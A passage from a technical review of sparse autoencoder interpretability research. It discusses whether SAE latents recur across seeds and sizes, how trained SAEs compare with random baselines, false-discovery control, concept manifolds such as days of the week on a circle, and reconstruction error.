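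A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child feature, such as "dog", occurs only with its parent, "pet". With enough latents, an SAE has one that is active whenever the parent is present and one for each child. The earlier result, that training favors absorption, rested on different assumptions. In the "short" example, both features always had a strength of 1, so a single latent could replace the pair without error. In this theorem, the strengths of parent and child vary separately, and the loss has no sparsity penalty, only a limit on the number of active latents.

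### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

If small SAEs find the most common features, larger SAEs should find them again. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the latents' strengths on the same texts, the figures were 60% and 66%. The share was lower for SAEs with 32,768 latents, at 49% and 39%, even though their latents needed matches in only two larger SAEs.

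Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as small SAEs had and added more specific latents, whereas k-means clusters all became smaller as their number grew. This is a real difference from clustering, but it is partly due to how many clusters or latents each method allows per text. K-means assigns each text to one cluster, so adding clusters must make them smaller on average, while an SAE with 128 active latents can use both broad and narrow latents on the same text.

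**Training data.** SAEs trained on two different sets of text should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one without any. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of mixtures. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the figure was usually close to zero. PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions become nearly arbitrary when several have similar variance. One mixture also contained all the data in the other four, so some pairs shared text.

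**Hierarchies.** Parent latents that disappear as SAEs grow should return in even larger SAEs. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on at least 88% of the test words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent was active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of "ab" words and 39% of "as" words, because more specific latents were active instead. With 131,072 latents, the best latent was active on at least 93% of every group. Latents for places and species also matched their categories best at the two largest SAE sizes.

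But k had changed along with size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, 128, the dip disappeared. So the parent latent may have been lost mostly because L0 was too low, and it may have returned more because L0 rose than because the SAE had more latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right L0, but it is weaker support for the idea that increasing size alone brings parent latents back.

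According to the theory, an SAE learns composite latents like "Einstein" when it has too few latents or too low an L0 to represent each atomic feature separately. Peng and colleagues call these composite latents molecules. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these.

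Leask and colleagues built the latents of a large SAE out of directions like those in a small one, while Peng and colleagues built the latents of a small SAE out of those in a large one. Both decompositions worked fairly well, so we can't tell which set of latents is elementary just because one breaks down into the other.

### How much do the two sides disagree?

In this comparison of the seed experiments, the Llama and Pythia-160M figures come from Paulo and Belrose, the GPT-2 figure from Gerasimov and colleagues, the Pythia-70M figures from Lim and colleagues, and the Gemini figures from a control experiment by Peng and colleagues.

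| Activations | Latents | What must match | Share matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,072 | encoder and decoder, two seeds | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | encoder and decoder, two seeds | 42% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder, average over 95 other seeds | 75% |
| Pythia-70M, residual stream, k = 64 | 8,192 | decoder, in all three seeds | 64% |
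| Pythia-70M, residual stream, k = 256 | 8,192 | decoder, in all three seeds | 3% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | decoder, two seeds | 92% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | decoder, two seeds | 87% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | decoder, two seeds | 54% |

The share of matched latents falls as the Gemini SAEs get larger, as Paulo and Belrose also found with theirs. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", while Peng and colleagues see promise in larger SAEs. The Gemini results fit both descriptions, because the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 even as the share falls. The falling share is a concern for anyone who wants a complete and unique list of features, but the larger SAEs do provide more reproducible latents.

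**Matching rules.** Some of the differences in the table arise because papers define a match differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports two counts. The looser one requires only a similar decoder direction in the other SAE, while the stricter one also requires the encoder to agree, as Paulo and Belrose do. Requiring one-to-one pairs made almost no difference for either Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues. Thresholds also vary. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 on GPT-2 but 0.4 on Gemma, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 and redundant in Gemma.

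A threshold of 0.7 is also too loose to show whether SAEs find the true directions. In the "short" example, one dictionary has the directions p and s, and the absorbed one has p and (p + s)/√2. The first directions are identical, and the second have a similarity of 0.707. If one SAE learned the true dictionary and another learned the absorbed one, all their latents would count as matched by decoder direction. Comparing activity wouldn't help much. The two "starts with S" latents differ on a fifth of S-words, but if S-words are a small share of all tokens, the correlation between the latents is still about 0.89. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched latents. This is good evidence that matched latents track nearly the same thing, but faults of this size could still be present.

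**Type of model.** A text embedding summarizes a whole passage, and developers train embedding models to place related texts close together. A language model's activation at one token also has to carry grammar, position and whatever else the model needs to predict the next token. Topics may well have a simpler structure than this mix of information. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. The results on GPT-2 and Pythia-70M suggest that a majority of latents can recur there too, but both models are small. The only result in the table from a model with billions of parameters is the 30% for Llama.

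**Common and rare features.** The recovery principle predicts that latents for common features will recur most. In a pair of latents where only one recurs, a random guess would identify it 50% of the time. Choosing the more frequently active latent identified it 80% to 92% of the time for matches between larger and smaller embedding SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, but only 61% of the time for matches between seeds on Pythia-70M. How closely a latent's decoder direction was surrounded by others in the same SAE was a much better predictor on Pythia-70M, at 82%. The two tests measured frequency differently, and Lim and colleagues left out the rarest latents, which makes frequency look less predictive. Even so, the result from Pythia-70M, the language model, supports the principle only weakly.

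Even the stronger results don't show that the recurring latents are atomic features. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't predict what share of latents should match, and neither a 70% nor a 30% match would refute it. A clustering algorithm can also find the same large, well-separated groups in every run while dividing the rest differently each time.

The theory requires the right L0, and the evidence from agreement suggests a low one. On Pythia-70M, raising k from 64 to 256 cut the share of stable latents from 64% to 3%. However, activations in that model have only 512 entries, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and most latents in those SAEs had stopped activating. A smaller increase in k had less effect on the embedding models. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of the 4,096 latents that persisted in all larger SAEs from 73% to 59% for Gemini and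 from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

However, *Sparse but Wrong* found signs that an L0 below about 200 makes latents mix several features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the embedding models, a higher k kept the parent latents from disappearing. A low L0 may therefore make SAEs agree partly by causing them to learn the same mixtures. Choosing the L0 at which different runs agree most could favor latents that are reproducible but wrong.

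## How well do sparse autoencoders do against random baselines?

Two SAEs can agree because their training favors the same mistakes, so researchers have also tried null tests. They build a version of the SAE, or of the language model, that lacks what the SAE is supposed to find, then score it the same way as the real one. A high score for the real SAE supports the true-basis claim only if the null version scores clearly lower.

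Reconstruction and readable labels both need to be compared with a baseline. On Pythia-70M, k-means reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs of the original ReLU design, so good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an SAE has found features. A readable label alone doesn't show this either, because it describes the texts on which a latent is active, and texts fall into recognizable groups whether or not a model has learned anything about them.

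In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with known true features, and on language models, where they made parts of the SAE random.

### A synthetic test

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. The features occurred independently. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

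When all 3,200 features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE each recovered only 3 of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a second version of the data, the most common features appeared in 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. On this data, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features.

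These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the true directions. They also show that small design details can matter a lot, since BatchTopK differs from TopK only in limiting the number of active latents per batch instead of per input. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artifact of the synthetic data, because on a real model the random versions of TopK were as competitive as the random versions of other designs. But that comparison used benchmark scores, and nobody can measure how well an SAE recovers true features on a real model.

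A recovery rate of 9% is also better than it sounds, because almost all the recovered features were among the most common, as expected from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. With the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%.

The data were also probably more crowded than a language model's activations. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add a random error of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to a reading along any other direction. About 40 inactive features would then have readings above 1, as high as a typical active feature's. For an SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the same calculation gives about 5 inactive features with readings that high. Crowding can't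 be the whole explanation, though, because TopK found nearly every feature when the features were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. At an L0 of 100, it was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. Explained variance was at least 77% in every case.

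### Freezing parts of the SAE

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions of each:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
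- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and never change. The SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.

They compared these versions on four measures. The first is explained variance. The second is an automated interpretability score, which here is the accuracy of a language model at predicting, from a latent's label, which passages activate it. The third is a probing test, which picks the latents most related to a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, and classifies texts from those latents alone. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both the second and third measures. The fourth is a causal editing test, which replaces some of the latents' values on one word with those from another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and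 how often other facts stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

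The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

No baseline matched the trained SAE on all three of interpretability, probing and editing, and all of them reconstructed activations less well. The paper's main claim, that the baselines match trained SAEs on these three measures, combines results from different baselines. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which does poorly at editing, while the interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

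Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference.

Some of the gaps are also larger than they look from accuracy alone. At layer 19 of Gemma, probes using five latents were 90% accurate with the trained BatchTopK SAE and 83% accurate with the best baseline, so the baseline's probes made 17 errors for every 10 made by the trained SAE's.

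The editing scores need even more careful reading. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail to change the intended fact but would leave all the other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to having no useful effect. On Llama, one frozen-decoder baseline had an explained variance of zero and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 at editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The editing test barely worked for any SAE in either layer, so the similar scores there are little evidence about what training adds.

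*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to compare 35 trained SAEs with SAEs that have random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect "oracle" SAE built from the true directions and strengths. A benchmark that doesn't rank the oracle well above the random versions is a poor way to compare SAEs that fall between them.

### How random are the baselines?

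When the decoder is frozen at random directions, the encoder can still learn, and it alone determines when a latent fires. Interpretability scores and probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, so a frozen decoder doesn't provide a random baseline for these tests. Freezing the encoder provides a better one, and yields far fewer interpretable latents. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues say this is because, among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept.

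The soft-frozen decoder did best on most measures, and it is also the least random of the three. A direction d of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to r and also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. It could be almost exactly a true feature direction w, because a random r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. The latent's direction would then have a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's activations.

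Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent starts with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But this covers only the random starting directions, and training can bring a latent much closer to the feature. Several latents can also represent a feature together. If ten latents with different random starts all have learned parts that point along the feature (u = w) and are active together at a strength of 1/6, those learned parts add up to exactly w. Their random parts mostly cancel and leave a squared error of about 0.18, so the group reproduces 82% of the feature.

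The paper's own experiments with stricter limits suggest that this freedom matters:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Largest part that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
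| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The frozen decoder in the last row, like the soft-frozen decoders, started from uniformly random directions. The one in the earlier table reconstructed activations better, partly because its random directions followed the overall statistics of real activations.

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing hardly change as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But when training can no longer change the decoder at all, explained variance falls from 0.69 to 0.43 and editing from 0.68 to 0.56. The small changes that training could still make at 0.95 evidently contributed much to both scores. Probing doesn't fall, as expected, because it doesn't use the decoder.

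They chose the limit of 0.8 based on ordinary training of one JumpReLU SAE. After a tenth of the training steps, it already explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while most of its decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. They suggest that SAEs may get most of their accuracy from small adjustments to random directions. But by the calculation above, a similarity of 0.8 still leaves room for substantial learning.

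If a benchmark gives similar scores to a trained SAE and a random one, we can't use it to tell whether the trained latents are real. An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, concludes only that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It offers the baselines as a standard check for new designs.

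### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced every weight in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In a second version they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and in a third they used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the activations carried no consistent information about the text.

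For each SAE, they labeled 100 latents. They then gave a language model each label with a marked passage and asked whether the marks showed the tokens on which the latent was active. SAEs on random and trained models got similar scores, while the control did much worse. The same was broadly true of reconstruction. The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, concluded that SAEs may give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute.

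A random model has learned nothing, but its input text has structure, which random layers can preserve. If an input is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂), which has the same features at the same strengths, in new directions. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random layers with a non-linearity can also preserve sparse structure, and perhaps strengthen it.

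They also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents at every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

Several replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE…*, explained the result by pointing out that a latent active on a single word is very easy to label, so an SAE full of such latents gets a high score. One reply noted that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as code. They couldn't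 make sense of the second kind, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

Heap and colleagues later retitled their paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new abstract limits the finding to "many settings" and concludes that a high average score on these metrics isn't enough on its own.

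The readable latents of a random model can't be features that the model learned. They are groups in the text, which is what the clustering view says SAEs find. Some latents of a trained model are probably also groups of this kind, but we can't tell how many from an average interpretability score. More abstract latents in later layers are better evidence of learned structure, but they could still be groupings that the model doesn't use.

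### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers can also test latents one at a time, by changing each one and seeing how the output changes. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this with a small synthetic model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The model represents only 22 of the features. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on it, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13, and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction.

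In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present, even though their similarities were above 0.999. In both cases the model had placed two features in opposite directions, w and −w. The SAE had learned one latent for the pair, which could fire only on the positive side. Bal ignored the sign of the similarity when matching, so that latent matched both features. A signed comparison, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, would have rejected the second match.

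These latents show that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but very good for steering it. Removing one of them had no effect on the feature at −w, because the latent was already inactive. But adding its decoder direction with a negative sign raised that feature 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

Bal also states in the abstract that up to 77% of matched features in the poor SAE were inert in this way. That figure represents 17 of 22 nearest matches, most of which were too dissimilar to meet the 0.90 standard for a match. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features met the standard, and 3 of their latents (17%) never fired.

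There is less evidence from real models so far. Bal looked for 83 hand-written concepts in a published GPT-2 SAE and lowered the standard for a match to 0.5, because the concept directions were only estimates. Seven concepts had a matching latent, but one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Latents that predict mistakes

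Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, asked whether latents that predict a wrong answer help to cause it. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to two Gemma 3 models and looked for latents whose activity predicted errors. They excluded latents that seemed to track the format of the prompt, the answer letters or the topic, leaving 55 to test. They turned each latent off, set it to its average or strengthened it, and did the same with randomly chosen active latents.

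Intervening on the selected latents at the question or the answer options changed the model's preference between the right answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random latents. The selected latents corrected only 0.19% of wrong answers, and random latents corrected 0.06%. In about 41,000 interventions, the selected latents turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, random latents had the larger effect.

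Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses latents to detect false statements. Their version predicted errors with a score of 0.775, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used random active latents scored 0.761, so choosing the latents carefully added little. The HalluSAE latents changed the model's preferences much more than the random ones did, but they didn't correct significantly more answers.

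Of the HalluSAE latents, 95.5% also failed the check for format and topic. This check is strict, because a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. About 59% of all latents would fail if the measures were unrelated. The HalluSAE latents fail more often than that, but those that fail may still track something besides format and topic.

A wrong answer may have many causes, so changing one latent might not fix it even if the latent were a true feature. The experiment is better evidence against the common practice of treating a latent as the cause of a model's mistakes because it is active when they occur.

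### Controlling false discoveries

The more latents a researcher checks, the more will seem related to a concept by chance. If none of 32,768 latents had anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% error rate would still pick out about 1,600. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes handling this with knockoffs, artificial copies that act as a null version of each latent.

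The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from originals and copies together. Each latent's score W is the size of the classifier's weight on the original minus the size of its weight on the copy. For a latent with no real connection to the labels, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many of those above t are there by luck. The method picks the smallest t for which

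(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept, on average.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labeled sentences from film reviews and q = 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it, which implies that at most 11 scored below −0.158.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a joint Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly because latents are usually zero. The paper also treats the other 383 latents as noise, but a latent can fail the test because there is too little data to detect its connection. It takes strongly negative scores as signs of misleading latents, though some negative scores are bound to occur by chance.

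Knockoffs also test only whether a latent helps predict labels people gave to the text, not whether the language model uses the latent. A latent for the word "terrible" in an SAE trained on a random model would probably pass.

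## Do language models have one set of true directions to find?

An SAE can recover a model's true directions only if the model's activations are sparse sums of directions from one list. If they aren't, a better loss or a larger SAE won't help, and the latents can at best be useful groupings of activations.

### Days of the week on a circle

The days of the week repeat in a cycle. If a model placed them along a single direction, from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, although they are neighbors. A circle avoids this by placing each day 51.4 degrees after the one before. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Moving ahead one day is then always the same rotation, including from Sunday to Monday.

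The circle takes up two dimensions, and neither means much on its own. The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a latent that measured only this coordinate would have the same value for both days. Such a concept doesn't obviously fit the linear representation hypothesis, which describes each feature by one direction and one strength.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curved shapes like this in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with values such as days, colors and temperatures, then plotted the activations with PCA. The days formed a ring, as in earlier studies, and the colors formed a curved surface with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They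 call these shapes concept manifolds, but admit that the word is "partly convention" and partly hope, since it is still unclear whether real activations fit the mathematical definition.

### How an SAE covers a curve

Latent strengths can't be negative, so covering every point on a circle around the origin takes at least three decoder directions, for example 120 degrees apart. The SAE could also learn one latent per day. Either set reconstructs all seven days exactly, but the second gives a sparser code:

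| Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three, 120 degrees apart, one of them on Monday | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Seven, one for each day | 1 | 1 |

An SAE with latents to spare will therefore learn seven, which are the same groups that k-means would find with seven clusters.

Unlike days of the week, temperature varies continuously, so no particular number of latents is the right one for a curve that represents it. Suppose activations fill a whole circle of radius 1 and an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The squared error is largest halfway between two latents, at sin²(180°/n). This is 0.19 for 7 latents and 0.05 for 14, so a larger SAE can always reduce its error by dividing the circle more finely. Rotating all the latents by ten degrees would leave the average error unchanged, so two training runs could easily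 put them in different places.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In compact capture, the same small group of latents spans the shape and describes every point on it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate parts. Dilution lies in between: many latents partly overlap, and no small group of them is enough to describe the whole shape. In a synthetic test, they placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of them. Capture worked best with about 4 active latents and got worse with fewer or more.

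Among SAEs of five designs trained on Llama with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256, those that explained at least 85% of the variance showed dilution, meaning that they used many more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the other end of the same curve, has a label about extreme heat.

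This is some of the best evidence for the clustering view. Each label is roughly accurate for its stretch of the curve, but the boundaries depend on the SAE. The five designs, for example, divided the days of the week differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts could also explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree. This would fit with what Gerasimov and colleagues found, that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run. But those latents tended to track surface features of the text, and the finding doesn't show that they lie on curves.

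An accurate SAE still preserves the shape but spreads it over many latents. To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or separately, after accounting for all the other latents. Grouping latents this way recovered the shapes for temperature, color and political bias, as well as one they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions didn't work. They regard all such grouping as a workaround until someone designs a method to find curved shapes directly.

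### Could separate features form a ring?

A ring in a PCA plot doesn't rule out one-dimensional features. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction of length 1, and days that occur in similar texts have similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 for neighboring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. PCA then places the seven days in a perfect ring, and the ring's two dimensions account for two-thirds of the variance. The seven directions are still linearly independent, and a dictionary with one latent per day would be the correct description.

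Bhalla and colleagues trace curved shapes to patterns in the training data, which fits this explanation. Their steering experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the output would also change smoothly if "Wednesday" and "Thursday" were separate features and the intervention weakened one while strengthening the other. Better tests would measure how much of the variation between days lies outside the plane of the ring, and check whether later layers use the angle itself, for example by rotating it to find the day four days after Saturday.

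The reply is less convincing for colors and temperatures. A model with one-dimensional features would need either a feature for every shade or a limited set of overlapping ones, and it's hard to see why any one such set would be the true one. A defender of true units could still say that they are subspaces of one or more dimensions. An SAE latent would then often be only part of a unit.

### What SAEs leave over

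The existence claim also requires an SAE to leave little of an activation undescribed, but in practice what it leaves out matters a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how latents in several layers interact would require inserting several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq also warned that a model might lose most of its features and still show only a small rise in prediction error.

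Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each activation x, they computed the error vector e = x − x̂ and fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

e ≈ Bx

Errors with different causes should differ in how well a linear map can predict them from the activation. If an SAE lacks a latent for a feature with direction w, its error contains w multiplied by the feature's strength. A linear map can recover that strength from the activation if other features interfere little, and so predict that part of the error. It can't predict errors that depend on which latents switched on.

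The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A linear probe also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, so how badly an SAE will reconstruct an activation can largely be predicted from the activation itself. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

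The linear part of the error shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if larger SAEs learn some of the missing features. The nonlinear part hardly changed with SAE size at a fixed L0 in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied. If these trends continue, a very wide SAE would still leave some error of both kinds. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it worse and had less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer undiscovered features. It still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

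One explanation is that part of each activation has no sparse description. Gao and colleagues had already speculated about this because the error of their SAEs seemed to level off above zero as they added latents. This explanation would count against the strict form of Peng and colleagues' atomic theory, in which activations are exact sparse sums.

The other explanation is that the SAEs are at fault. Engels and colleagues tested one version of this by replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search for a better code, using the same decoder directions. The nonlinear error fell only slightly, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. But the search couldn't correct a wrong dictionary or an L0 that is too low. If 200 features are active and the SAE can represent only 60, it has to drop 140, and which ones it drops depends on which other features are active. That would produce nonlinear error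 even if every activation were a perfect sparse sum. It would also explain why the nonlinear error stayed constant at a fixed L0 and fell when L0 rose. These possibilities weaken the nonlinear error as evidence against true directions.

### Latents that are active most of the time

Some of the remainder may come from signals present on most tokens. SAEs learn some latents for such signals, called dense latents, which look like a failure of the method. Gao and colleagues found pairs of them in GPT-2 with nearly opposite decoder directions. They guessed that training had gone wrong and that the second latent was only canceling mistakes in the first.

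Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace that its dense latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE did learn dense latents. So dense latents reflect something in the activations, but the test doesn't show that the original SAE chose the right directions within the subspace its dense latents span.

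The opposite pairs arise because a latent's strength can't be negative. An SAE therefore needs two latents, one for w and one for −w, to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most dense latents active on more than 30% of tokens had an opposite partner.

Sun and colleagues identified what many of the dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. Others make the model more likely to predict words that begin with a certain letter. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. When the researchers removed the information along the pair's direction, the model became more confident, and this effect mostly disappeared if they prevented a later step from rescaling the activation.

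Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to change meaning with the text, which makes them the hardest to reconcile with true directions. One pair marked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, but health care and a press conference in another. Steering along either latent's direction moved the model's output toward the topic that latent had marked in that passage. A language model compared the outputs with examples on which the latents were active to determine which latent each output matched. For 11 such pairs, the comparison was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

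If these latents mark whatever the current topic is, their directions work more like variables in a computer program than like features with a fixed meaning, such as "this text is in French". But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each direction has a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to recognize. In either case, dense latents mainly count against the part of the existence claim that says the directions are sparse. A model could combine thousands of sparse directions with a few dozen dense ones, and an SAE that must keep its code sparse would represent the dense ones poorly.

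### Structure in the text or in the model?

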